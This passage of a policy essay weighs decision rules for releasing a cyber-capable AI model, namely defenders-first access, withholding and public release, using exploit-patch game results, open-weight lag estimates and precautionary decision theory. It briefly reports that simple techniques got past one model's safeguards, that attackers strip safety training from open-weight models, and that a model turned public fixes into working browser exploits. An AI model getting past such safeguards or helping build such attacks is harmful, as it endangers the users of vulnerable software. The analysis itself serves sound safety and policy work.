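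The same limit applies to some kinds of cybercrime. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Much of the harm that Anterola and colleagues estimated for a public release comes from phishing and business email fraud, which also work by deceiving people. Several months of early access to a model that finds software flaws might do little to reduce that harm.

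Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, and say that these could still justify it.

### A race between exploit and patch

*The Oracle's Gambit* represents defenders' head start as a mathematical game of 48 weekly rounds and calculates how long the head start should last. The developer chooses a window, the number of rounds during which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. A window of zero means immediate public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole game.

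The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, about 11% of them a week, which matches an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which it can then use every week. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the patch fixed.

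Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. A step that succeeds 25% of the time takes four weeks on average. The success rates in the paper therefore imply how long each side would take, on average, to deal with a single flaw.

| AI models in use | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
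| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer model makes both faster, but the attacker's average lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender has the newer model, the patch ships first. Attackers can still do damage because most users have not yet installed the patch.

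### What the gap is worth

The developer in the game chooses the window with the highest payoff:

payoff = defender welfare − (cost of delay per round × number of rounds)

Defender welfare is the damage from attacks plus a small cost for the defender's work, expressed as a negative number. One week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched does one unit of damage, and the damage falls as users install the patch. These are the results with two flaws, before subtracting the cost of delay.

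| AI models in use | Attack frequency | Defender welfare |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 0.27 | −13.79 |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 0.34 | −13.22 |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | −9.47 |

Moving both attackers and defenders from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to the far stronger Mythos Preview improves defender welfare by only 0.57, while keeping attackers one model behind improves it by 3.75. *The Oracle's Gambit* concludes that defenders' welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on the level they share.

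That conclusion fits these models better than it fits AI in general. The paper attributes the result to the defender's longer list of steps, but the models' skills also grew unevenly. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of building an exploit in a given week rose from 4% to 26%, while the chance of successfully testing a patch rose from 12% to 37%. At GPT-4o's rates, an average patch would ship after about 35 weeks and an average exploit would take 39, so the defender would finish first despite having more steps. A future model that was mainly better at writing and testing patches might therefore help defenders even if everyone received it at once. The paper's sensitivity test supports this, as writing and testing patches had the largest effect on defender welfare.

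For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with public release, it improves defender welfare by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. At the paper's chosen penalty of 0.05 per round, the delay subtracts 1.2, leaving a net gain of 2.28. Extending the head start to all 48 rounds would improve welfare by only another 0.27, while the added delay would subtract another 1.2.

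### The value of benefits inside the delay cost

This is still a subtraction rule. The game improves the estimate of harm by accounting for who finishes first, but the developer then averages over all the ways the race could go and subtracts the losses from waiting. If those losses are large enough, the rule favors public release however much damage the attacks do.

The delay cost has to cover everything lost while people wait for the model, including software they could have written with it, research they could have done, and the developer's revenue. *The Oracle's Gambit* could not base this cost on public data. It tried a range of values and chose 0.05, which lies in the band where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. The 168-day figure depends on that choice.

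Suppose a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw does $1 billion of damage. At a delay cost of 0.05, a week of public access is then worth $50 million. The 24-week head start improves defender welfare by $3.48 billion and costs $1.2 billion in delayed public access. If a week of public access were worth more than $145 million, the 24-week head start would be worse than public release, though a shorter one might still be better.

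The invented example from the earlier sections has a similar break-even point. Counting only security, defenders-first release came out $11.54 billion ahead of public release. If defenders get a 24-week head start, public release would be better overall if each week of delay cost people more than about $480 million in other benefits.

A developer that loses customers to a rival during the window also has a reason to shorten it, even if a longer one would be better for society. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that future work look for incentives to correct it.

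### How firm the estimates are

The weekly success rates in the game are estimates from a language model, GPT-5.1, and nobody has measured them. GPT-5.1 role-played five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert used the AI models' test results to estimate the chance of success at each step.

To allow for disagreement among the simulated experts, *The Oracle's Gambit* drew 150 random sets of rates for each new model and solved the game again with each set. Defenders-first release was the best choice in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview and in 80% to 87% for three earlier models. The draws used a game with one flaw, and the median best window for Mythos Preview in that game was 12 rounds, or 84 days. The 95% figure therefore supports giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't show whether the head start should last 168 days.

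The draws also understate the uncertainty. They varied the success rates but held the delay cost fixed, and five roles played by one language model can share the same mistake. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts predicted less total harm than human experts did, and the same bias could affect these rates. The best window also depends heavily on the number of flaws, and it doubled when the number went from one to two. The paper stops at three because the calculation becomes so large, but the defenders in Project Glasswing had thousands to deal with. Slow patching and staff shortages could leave many of those unfixed at the end of any window.

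Some of the other simplifications bias the result in opposite directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real security team can do. The attacker cares only about damage and doesn't have to pay for attacks, so the game probably overstates how often they happen.

The game has no equivalent of the disaster state in the invented example. An attacker can do at most one unit of damage a week, so the worst possible total is 48 units.

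### Leaks and published fixes

The game assumes that attackers cannot use the new model until the window ends, but someone could steal it or a vetted user could share access. If attackers obtained the model on the first day and the developer, unaware of the theft, kept it from everyone else for 24 weeks, the defenders' gain of 3.48 would disappear and the loss of 1.2 from the delay would remain. On the paper's figures, defenders-first release would still beat public release unless the chance of such a theft exceeded about 66%, because a theft gives attackers no more than a public release would have. The risk of theft matters more when comparing defenders-first release with withholding, if fewer people have access to a withheld model.

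Defenders can also leak information about a flaw when they fix it. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before users receive it, and attackers can study that code to learn about the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model used published fixes to build a working attack on each of six successive versions of the Firefox browser before those fixes had reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, though the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed.

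These results are hard to reconcile with the rates in *The Oracle's Gambit*, which imply that an attacker with Opus 4.6 would need about six weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit. The paper's game also lets attackers study a patch only after it ships, which leaves out the earlier period that Ament and colleagues exploited. *The Oracle's Gambit* found that the speed of turning patches into exploits had little effect on its results, but the attacker in its calculations had another route that was about as fast. A route that takes two days could matter much more. During a head start, defenders may publish thousands of fixes, and each one could help an attacker who has only an older model. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster.

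### How long attackers stay behind

A head start also ends if attackers get an equally capable model from somebody else, most likely an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights). A head start can therefore last no longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The score combines about fifteen tests, and Epoch AI notes that most measure how well a model builds exploits. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to when attackers catch up, but a poor guide to how well open-weight models repair flaws.

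A lag of six to seven months is roughly 183 to 213 days, so a 168-day window would fit inside it with two to six weeks to spare. Other estimates leave less time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on earlier open-weight models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from short tests of particular skills. The seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these simulations. If four months is right, a 168-day window would last about six weeks too long. Raschka (2026) calculated a lag in general ability of only 93 days in December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The 84-day window from the game with one flaw is shorter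 than all of these estimates.

Defenders probably had a head start of about five months with Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August, at first only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have caught up completely, since counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

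A lag of four months gives defenders enough time to repair many flaws, provided that they start at once. AISI measured a lag of at least that long in July 2026, and by the paper's rates an average patch takes about ten weeks to ship with Mythos Preview. Some people think the lag is already too short for restrictions to be worth the trouble. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June, before AISI's measurement, that progress in open-weight models had settled the question of limiting access.

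Defenders have to start at once, because the developer's rivals keep working whether or not defenders have access. If a developer spends two months choosing partners and drafting contracts, and its rivals catch up after five months, defenders have a head start of only three months. A developer can therefore gain more by vetting partners before the model is ready than by extending the early-access period by a few weeks.

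Waiting loses its value gradually, because attackers benefit from each improvement in open-weight models even before one of them fully matches the new model. Once one does, each further week of restriction carries the same penalty as before but gives defenders no additional lead. If attackers catch up after 17 weeks, the last seven weeks of a 24-week hold would waste 0.35 in the game's units.

Koessler and colleagues' warning about counting rivals' unreleased models also applies to the length of a window. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their suggestion is a good reason not to release a model before anyone else has matched it. It is a weaker reason once an equivalent open-weight model has appeared, because no developer can then restore the gap by waiting.

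Once attackers can download the open-weight model, continuing to restrict the closed one can make defenders worse off, because a hospital or small software project outside the vetted group still can't use it. Those defenders can use the open-weight model too, but if the closed model is better at writing and testing patches, withholding it slows them down when they already have more steps to complete than attackers do.

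## Giving extra weight to bad and worst outcomes

The subtraction rule and the game of exploit and patch both rank release options by their average result. But many people would pay more than $8 billion to avoid a 1% chance of losing $800 billion, even though the average loss is only $8 billion. A developer that shares this preference can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The rules for doing this range from mild adjustments of the average to minimax, which compares options only by their worst outcomes.

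*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons someone might give bad outcomes extra weight. They may be averse to risk, accepting the probabilities but giving bad outcomes more weight than a probability-weighted average would. Or they may think nobody can state the probabilities exactly, and so decide as if they were unfavourable.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes a bet that helps distinguish distrust of the probabilities from dislike of risk. An urn holds 250 balls, and nobody will disclose the mix of colors. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000, and drawing a green one loses $1,000. Someone who refuses this bet but would accept it if the urn were known to be half blue distrusts the probabilities. Someone who would refuse in both cases dislikes the risk. Better evidence about the mix would help the first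 person but not the second.

### The average of the worst 5%

Investors face a similar problem with assets that usually gain a little and occasionally lose a lot. A popular measure in finance is value at risk, the loss that an investment has a given probability, such as 95%, of not exceeding. For public release in the invented example, that figure is $20 billion, and it would stay the same if the disaster cost $8 trillion, because the disaster's 1% chance puts it beyond the 95% mark.

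Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked instead with conditional value at risk, which is the average loss beyond that mark. At the 95% level:

conditional value at risk = sum of (each loss in the worst 5% × its probability) ÷ 5%

This early version assumed that losses vary smoothly. The invented example has only three possible results for each option, and the edge of the worst 5% falls in the middle of "attackers lead". Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, deal with such cases by splitting the state. The worst 5% then consists of the whole 1% disaster and 4 of the 39 percentage points of "attackers lead". In billions of dollars a year:

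- public release: (1% × 800 + 4% × 20) ÷ 5% = net harm of 176
- defenders-first release: (1% × 300 − 4% × 6) ÷ 5% = net harm of 55.2
- withholding: 0

A developer that looks only at the worst 5% therefore withholds the model.

The 5% figure is a choice, and the developer can make the rule more cautious by lowering it or less cautious by raising it. Averaging over 100% of outcomes is the same as subtraction. Averaging over the worst 1% or less gives the single worst outcome, as under minimax. Between these extremes, defenders-first release beats withholding only if the average covers more than about the worst 43% of outcomes, and public release beats withholding only if it covers more than about the worst 93%.

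A developer that judges releases only by the worst 5% of outcomes also ignores most of what the model does for defenders. Defenders-first release would get the same result whether it averted $28 billion or $28 trillion of harm when defence keeps up. Blending the worst 5% with the plain average avoids this. In the example, defenders-first release beats withholding if the worst 5% gets less than about 20% of the weight, while public release beats withholding only if that weight is below about 1.2%.

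Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, counts every outcome but gives more weight to the worse ones. In one version, a person squares the probability of getting a given outcome or a better one. The weight on defence keeping up then falls from 60% to 36%, while the weight on attackers leading rises from 39% to about 62% and the weight on disaster rises from 1% to about 2%. With these weights, public release has a net harm of $17.5 billion, but defenders-first release still has a net benefit of $6.4 billion. Cubing the probabilities reduces that benefit to $0.8 billion, and raising them to the fourth power makes withholding the best choice.

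Buchak considers a wide range of attitudes to risk reasonable when people choose for themselves. She argues that when people choose for others whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should presume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could hold. A developer deciding whether to release a model is choosing for the hospitals and small firms that would bear the losses, and it doesn't know their attitudes to risk.

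Buchak also points out that attitudes to risk matter less when people take a similar gamble many times. Suppose developers made fifty defenders-first releases like the one in the example, with independent results. There would be about a 40% chance of at least one disaster, but about a 99% chance that the fifty releases together would do more good than harm. This favours plain subtraction for a long series of releases, unless disasters tend to cluster or one does damage that later gains cannot repair.

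### The worst probability in a range

Every result so far takes the 1% probability of disaster as given. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 for people who can give a range of probabilities but no single figure within it:

value of an option = its lowest expected net benefit under any probabilities in the range

They derived the rule from assumptions about consistent choice. One is that a person who likes two gambles equally will like a mixture of them at least as much, because a mixture can protect against not knowing the odds.

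Suppose the developer thinks the probability of disaster lies between 0.1% and 5%. Any increase in it lowers the probability that attackers lead by the same amount, and the probability that defence keeps up stays at 60%. Both forms of release do worst when the probability of disaster is 5%. Public release then has an expected net harm of $29 billion, so the developer rejects it. For defenders-first release, the probability-weighted gains are $14.4 billion if defence keeps up and $2.1 billion if attackers lead, and the probability-weighted loss from disaster is $15 billion. This leaves an expected net benefit of $1.5 billion, so the developer chooses defenders-first release.

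This choice is less cautious than the one based on the worst 5% of outcomes, even though the calculation multiplies the probability of disaster by five. A developer that distrusts the probabilities in this way still counts the good outcomes in full, while averaging only the worst 5% leaves them out.

In this example, the developer doesn't need to be pessimistic to choose defenders-first release. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a stricter test, which an option passes only if it does at least as well as its rival under every probability in the range. Defenders-first release passes this test against both alternatives, so an optimist and a pessimist who accept the same range should agree on it. They would disagree about whether public release is better than withholding, because public release has a net benefit of $9.2 billion at 0.1% and a net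 harm of $29 billion at 5%.

But the margin at the top of the range is small. If the range went up to 6%, defenders-first release would do $1.6 billion of net harm at that probability, and the developer would withhold the model. A developer would find it hard to justify ending the range at exactly 5%. Doubts about the other states have a similar effect. If disaster had a 5% probability and the chance that defence keeps up could be as low as 50%, defenders-first release would do $0.3 billion of net harm.

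### The largest regret

Some rules use no probabilities. Savage set out minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The regret of an option in a given state is how much worse it does than the best option for that state:

regret = net benefit of the best option in that state − net benefit of this option

The developer finds the largest regret for each option and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. These are the regrets in the example, in billions of dollars a year.

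| State | Public release | Defenders-first release | Withholding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defence keeps up | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Attackers lead | 26 | 0 | 6 |
| Disaster | 800 | 300 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **800** | **300** | **30** |

The developer withholds, because the most it could regret is missing the $30 billion that public release would have averted if defence kept up.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others comes out best. Suppose the developer adds a reckless fourth option that would avert $310 billion of harm if defence keeps up and cause $1 trillion of harm otherwise. The largest regret for withholding rises to $310 billion, because withholding now misses much more if defence keeps up. The largest regret for defenders-first release stays at $300 billion, so the developer switches to it, even though neither option has changed.

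### The worst outcome

Minimax needs less information than any other rule in this group. In *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, Wald (1945) developed it for choosing between statistical procedures. Philosophers and lawyers usually call it maximin, since minimizing the greatest harm is the same as maximizing the lowest benefit. In the example, the worst outcomes are a net harm of $800 billion for public release, $300 billion for defenders-first release, and zero for withholding, so the developer withholds.

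Minimax only requires a developer to rank outcomes from best to worst. Minimax regret also requires amounts, because regret is the difference between two results. Using amounts lets missed benefits influence the decision. If disaster under defenders-first release caused a net harm of only $25 billion, a developer using minimax would still withhold the model, because a $25 billion loss is worse than zero. A developer using minimax regret would release to defenders first, because its maximum regret would be $25 billion, compared with $30 billion for withholding.

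People disagree about whether minimax or minimax regret is the precautionary rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because leaving the lake alone could mean missing the chance to save it. Minimax favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst possible result is a lake that is both dead and polluted. Hansson considers minimax the cautious rule because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

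Savage came to have a low opinion of minimax rules. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of a school of statistics that tried to do without personal judgments of probability.

### How the list of states decides the result

Neither minimax nor minimax regret uses the 1% probability of disaster, so lowering it to one in a billion would leave both choices unchanged. Deleting the disaster state, however, switches both to defenders-first release. The worst outcomes are then a net harm of $20 billion for public release, a net benefit of $6 billion for defenders-first release and zero for withholding. The largest regrets are $26 billion, $6 billion and $30 billion, respectively.

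The table compares the choices under each rule with and without the disaster state. When that state is left out, its 1% probability is added to "attackers lead".

| Rule | With disaster | Without disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Defenders-first | Defenders-first |
| Squared probabilities | Defenders-first | Defenders-first |
| Worst case over a range of probabilities | Defenders-first | Defenders-first |
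| Average of the worst 5% | Withhold | Defenders-first |
| Minimax regret | Withhold | Defenders-first |
| Minimax | Withhold | Defenders-first |

Every decision rule gives the same answer if the list of possible outcomes leaves out disaster. Whoever writes the list can therefore determine the choice under minimax without stating a probability. An opponent of release can add a worse outcome, and a supporter can leave one out as far-fetched. Adding outcomes also works against withholding, since anyone can describe a catastrophe that the withheld model would have prevented.

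A developer might try to avoid the problem by treating all states as equally likely. With three states, disaster has a probability of one third, and defenders-first release has an expected net harm of $90 billion. If the developer divides each of the other two states into thirty versions with the same results, the probability of disaster falls below 2%, and the release has an expected net benefit of about $10 billion. Sunstein calls this principle of equal probabilities "essentially arbitrary", because a lack of information about probabilities is no reason to believe they are equal.

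### Gardiner's conditions for minimax

Few people defend minimax as a rule for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, described it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner turned those circumstances into a test for public policy. Under his test, decision-makers should follow minimax if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and would otherwise risk outcomes that are both realistic and unacceptable.

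Release decisions nearly meet the condition about probabilities, at least for disasters. Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as "still highly unreliable". But a developer that cannot name a probability may still know something about it. Sunstein calls it bounded uncertainty when people know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 1% to 5%. If a developer can defend a range of 0.1% to 5%, minimax would not use that knowledge, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would be a better choice.

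The condition about gains is much harder to meet. In the example, withholding the model gives up $24 billion to $30 billion of averted harm if defence keeps up, along with all the model's other uses. Gardiner argues that climate policy meets this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein replies that higher energy prices would probably add to poverty and unemployment. He similarly argues that removing the worst cases from AI would also remove large gains in money, health and safety.

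The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. He takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, however much people want the gain. This makes the condition easier to meet, but it also moves the argument away from minimax and towards absolute limits on catastrophe. A model with unusual abilities in biology might meet even the original condition. Defenders against biological attacks have no equivalent of a quick patch, so they might lose little if a developer withheld the model.

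A disaster that more than doubled the yearly cost of cybercrime would probably be unacceptable, especially if it shut down hospitals or power supplies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. In the example, withholding the model meets that requirement only because it is the baseline.

If outcomes must be realistic to count, opponents of a release can't win every argument by inventing worse disasters. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. A developer that uses minimax because it cannot estimate probabilities must therefore still estimate at least one of them roughly.

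So Gardiner's conditions give little support for using minimax on a model that helps defenders as much as the one in the example. They fit better when a model offers defenders little and could plausibly contribute to a disaster. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the whole approach, arguing that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

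### Sunstein's case for and against

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considers the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. In the 2024 paper, he imagines a new technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A regulator following minimax would ban it, although the possible loss is far smaller than the possible gain.

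Sunstein also worries about applying minimax repeatedly. A society that pays to remove every potential catastrophe may have nothing left to spend on preventing very bad harms that are 90% likely. Similarly, a developer that withheld every model that might contribute to a disaster would deny defenders help against the fraud and ransomware that happen every day.

But Sunstein rejects one of the standard objections to minimax. Economists have argued that it makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid any chance of something worse. Sunstein answers that they are assuming the person has probabilities to work with. If nobody can assign any, choosing the safest option does not reveal how much the person dislikes risk. He concedes that the objection can work when people know that all the probabilities in a range are small. The objection has some force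 in the example, since a developer following minimax would withhold the model even if it knew that the chance of disaster was at most 0.1%.

Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. He thinks minimax makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case, the possible gains are similar, and caution does not require giving up too much. In the example, this reasoning is a good argument for preferring defenders-first release to public release. The developer gives up $6 billion of the best-case gain ($30 billion minus $24 billion) and reduces the worst-case loss by $500 billion. The argument for withholding the model entirely is weaker, since the developer would give up the remaining $24 billion gain to avoid the remaining $300 billion loss.

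Sunstein thinks no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases and that they require judgment. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be unwise. AI is one of his examples, and he accepts that some of the precautions may turn out to be excessive.

### Whether withholding is a safe floor

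Minimax favours withholding a model only if withholding is safe. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes this objection more generally, arguing that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every course carries some risk of harm.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe applies a similar argument to AI in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us...* (July 2026). He argues that attackers already have powerful models, since open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones and attackers can make them more useful by removing their safety training and training them for attacks. Attackers are unlikely to rely much on a closed model, he argues, because its developer would monitor and block them. Restrictions on closed models would therefore do little to stop attackers and would take good tools away from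 defenders.

Saxe also expects defenders to gain more than attackers if both have access, because defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation, so it gains less from a new model. Saxe wants developers to make closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because he considers it dangerous for democracies to run their computer systems on Chinese ones.

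Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the security company Aisle, reaches a similar conclusion about restrictions in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. She compares them with the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. She also thinks small organisations would suffer most, because large ones can make up for missing tools with staff and money.

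To account for the objection, suppose the table measured all three options against a world in which nobody has a model this capable. The harm under withholding would then be above zero, because attackers could still do damage with other models. The next table gives the net harm in the disaster state, in billions of dollars a year, under four invented assumptions. Minimax depends only on these figures because the other two states are much less harmful.

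| What attackers can do with other models | Public release | Defenders-first release | Withholding | Choice under minimax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 300 | 0 | Withhold |
| Some damage | 800 | 300 | 200 | Withhold |
| More damage than defenders-first release would allow | 800 | 300 | 400 | Defenders-first |
| Nearly everything they could do with this one | 700 | 750 | 800 | Public |

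The last row is closest to Saxe's view. Restricting the model hinders attackers almost not at all, so each additional defender with access reduces the harm. In that case, even a developer that cared only about the worst outcome would release the model publicly.

The developer's choice changes at similar points under the other cautious rules. If the figures for the two forms of release stay at $800 billion and $300 billion, and withholding does no harm in the other two states, a developer using minimax switches to defenders-first release once withholding would do more than $300 billion of harm in a disaster. The threshold is $276 billion for the average of the worst 5% and $270 billion for minimax regret. Saxe's argument is therefore about how much damage attackers could do without this particular model, not about the rules themselves.

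Baloo gives the best reply to that claim, although she does not find it persuasive overall. Limits on access may not stop the most determined attackers, but they slow the spread of new abilities, raise attackers' costs and reduce the number of people who can quickly turn a new technique into an attack. If that is right, attackers using other models would do much less damage than attackers using this one, and the upper rows of the table are more realistic.

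Some of Saxe's evidence also concerns ordinary attacks more than disasters. Elite attackers who can already break into any company may gain little from using a new model to break into one more. A disaster might depend on many less skilled people gaining that ability at once, or on a kind of attack that no other model can yet carry out. Saxe also pointed out that AI had not yet caused the crisis that supporters of restrictions seemed to expect. But he wrote before GLM-5.3 appeared in August, so his experience came from a period when attackers had weaker open-weight models.

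The right choice can change within months. Withholding a new model may come close to guaranteeing the safe worst case that minimax requires while no other model matches it, but that stops being true as open-weight models catch up. A developer that withholds a model out of caution therefore has to keep checking what attackers can do with the alternatives.

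## Ruling out catastrophes before counting benefits

Minimax ignores how likely the worst outcome is. A developer can instead decide how large a chance of catastrophe it will accept and reject every release option with a larger chance, no matter how much fraud that option would prevent. It then chooses the most beneficial option that remains.

### Strict priority

Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority because it resembles the order of words in a dictionary, where second letters matter only if the first letters match. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) defines one moral requirement as having lexical priority over another if violating the first once is worse than violating the second any number of times. In the usual example, someone who gives lives lexical priority over headaches would cause a trillion mild headaches rather than kill one innocent person.

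A developer who gave strict priority to avoiding catastrophe would compare the release options' chances of catastrophe and consider benefits only if those chances were equal. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses the same idea to state the precautionary principle mathematically for environmental disasters.

Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad and then subtracting harms from benefits fails to separate likely catastrophes from unlikely ones, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% for one drug, 1% for another and one in 100 million for the third. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three drugs are equally bad, and the doctor may give any of them. Strict priority avoids this mistake by comparing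 the chances of death directly, so the doctor must give the safest drug.

Strict priority is a problem because real options almost never have exactly equal chances of catastrophe. Driving to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend's headache carries a tiny risk of killing someone, so strict priority forbids the trip however bad the headache is. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that nearly everything that could happen has some probability above zero, so a rule against any chance of a given harm rules out nearly every action.

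Under strict priority, a difference in catastrophic risk too small to measure can decide whether a developer releases a model. Suppose defenders-first release raised the probability of a catastrophe by one in a billion compared with withholding the model. The developer would have to withhold it, even if releasing it would end ordinary cybercrime. If release instead lowered the probability by the same amount, the developer would have to release the model, even if ordinary cybercrime doubled as a result.

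Huemer also considers a rule that applies only when the harm is certain. Such a rule would almost never affect a decision, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set the limit at some probability between zero and certainty.

### A limit on the chance of catastrophe

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a given severity, such as a 0.1% chance of a net loss above $500 billion. The developer first discards the options that exceed the threshold, then chooses among the rest by subtracting harms from benefits.

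The economist A. D. Roy proposed an early rule of this kind for investors in 1952. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) explain in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* that the investor chooses a level of wealth that would count as a disaster, then minimises the probability of ending up below it. A developer with a risk threshold instead reduces the probability of disaster only until it is low enough, then looks for the largest benefit.

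*Moral priorities under risk* (2020), by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, similarly defends lexical priority by letting people ignore sufficiently small risks. According to Smith, Lee-Stronach accepts that the threshold below which a risk can be ignored may vary with the moral stakes and with how much time and money the decision-maker has.

The table gives what a developer needs to apply a threshold to the invented example.

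| Option | Chance of net loss above $500 billion | Chance of net loss above $250 billion | Expected net benefit, $ billion a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public release | 1% | 1% | 2.2 |
| Defenders-first release | 0 | 1% | 13.74 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer allows at most a 0.1% chance of a net loss above $500 billion, public release is ruled out, and releasing to defenders first is better than withholding. If the developer lowers the loss threshold to $250 billion, with the same facts and the same permitted probability, only withholding remains.

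Subtraction also favours defenders-first release, so the $500 billion threshold does not change the choice here. It would change the choice if the benefits of public release outside security exceeded those of defenders-first release by more than $11.54 billion a year. Subtraction would then favour public release, but the threshold would still exclude it, even if the difference were a trillion dollars.

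### Losses that nobody can repay

One argument for a threshold is that some losses prevent the later gains that could have made up for them. For example, a gambler might repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. Each bet is very favourable on average. After ten rounds, the gambler's average wealth is about 357 times the starting amount, but there is a 65% chance of having nothing. The average is high only because of the 35% of cases in which the gambler never loses.

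The argument depends on where ruin begins. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a loss of $500 billion would be terrible for its victims but would be less than 0.5% of a year's output. The disaster in the example is probably not ruin in the gambler's sense, unless it also destroyed institutions or services that people could not rebuild. The legal scholar Richard Posner reserves the word "catastrophe" for very unlikely harms "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with earlier events. A developer relying on the argument from ruin would need to set its threshold at harm of that kind, well above $500 billion.

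Another argument is that small savings for many people may not justify a risk of mass death. If a model saves 100,000 people $100 each, the $10 million total is enough to offset one expected death at the value of life used earlier. Many people would reject that trade, especially because the people who save money are not the ones who die. They would object more strongly to risking thousands of lives to prevent routine fraud.

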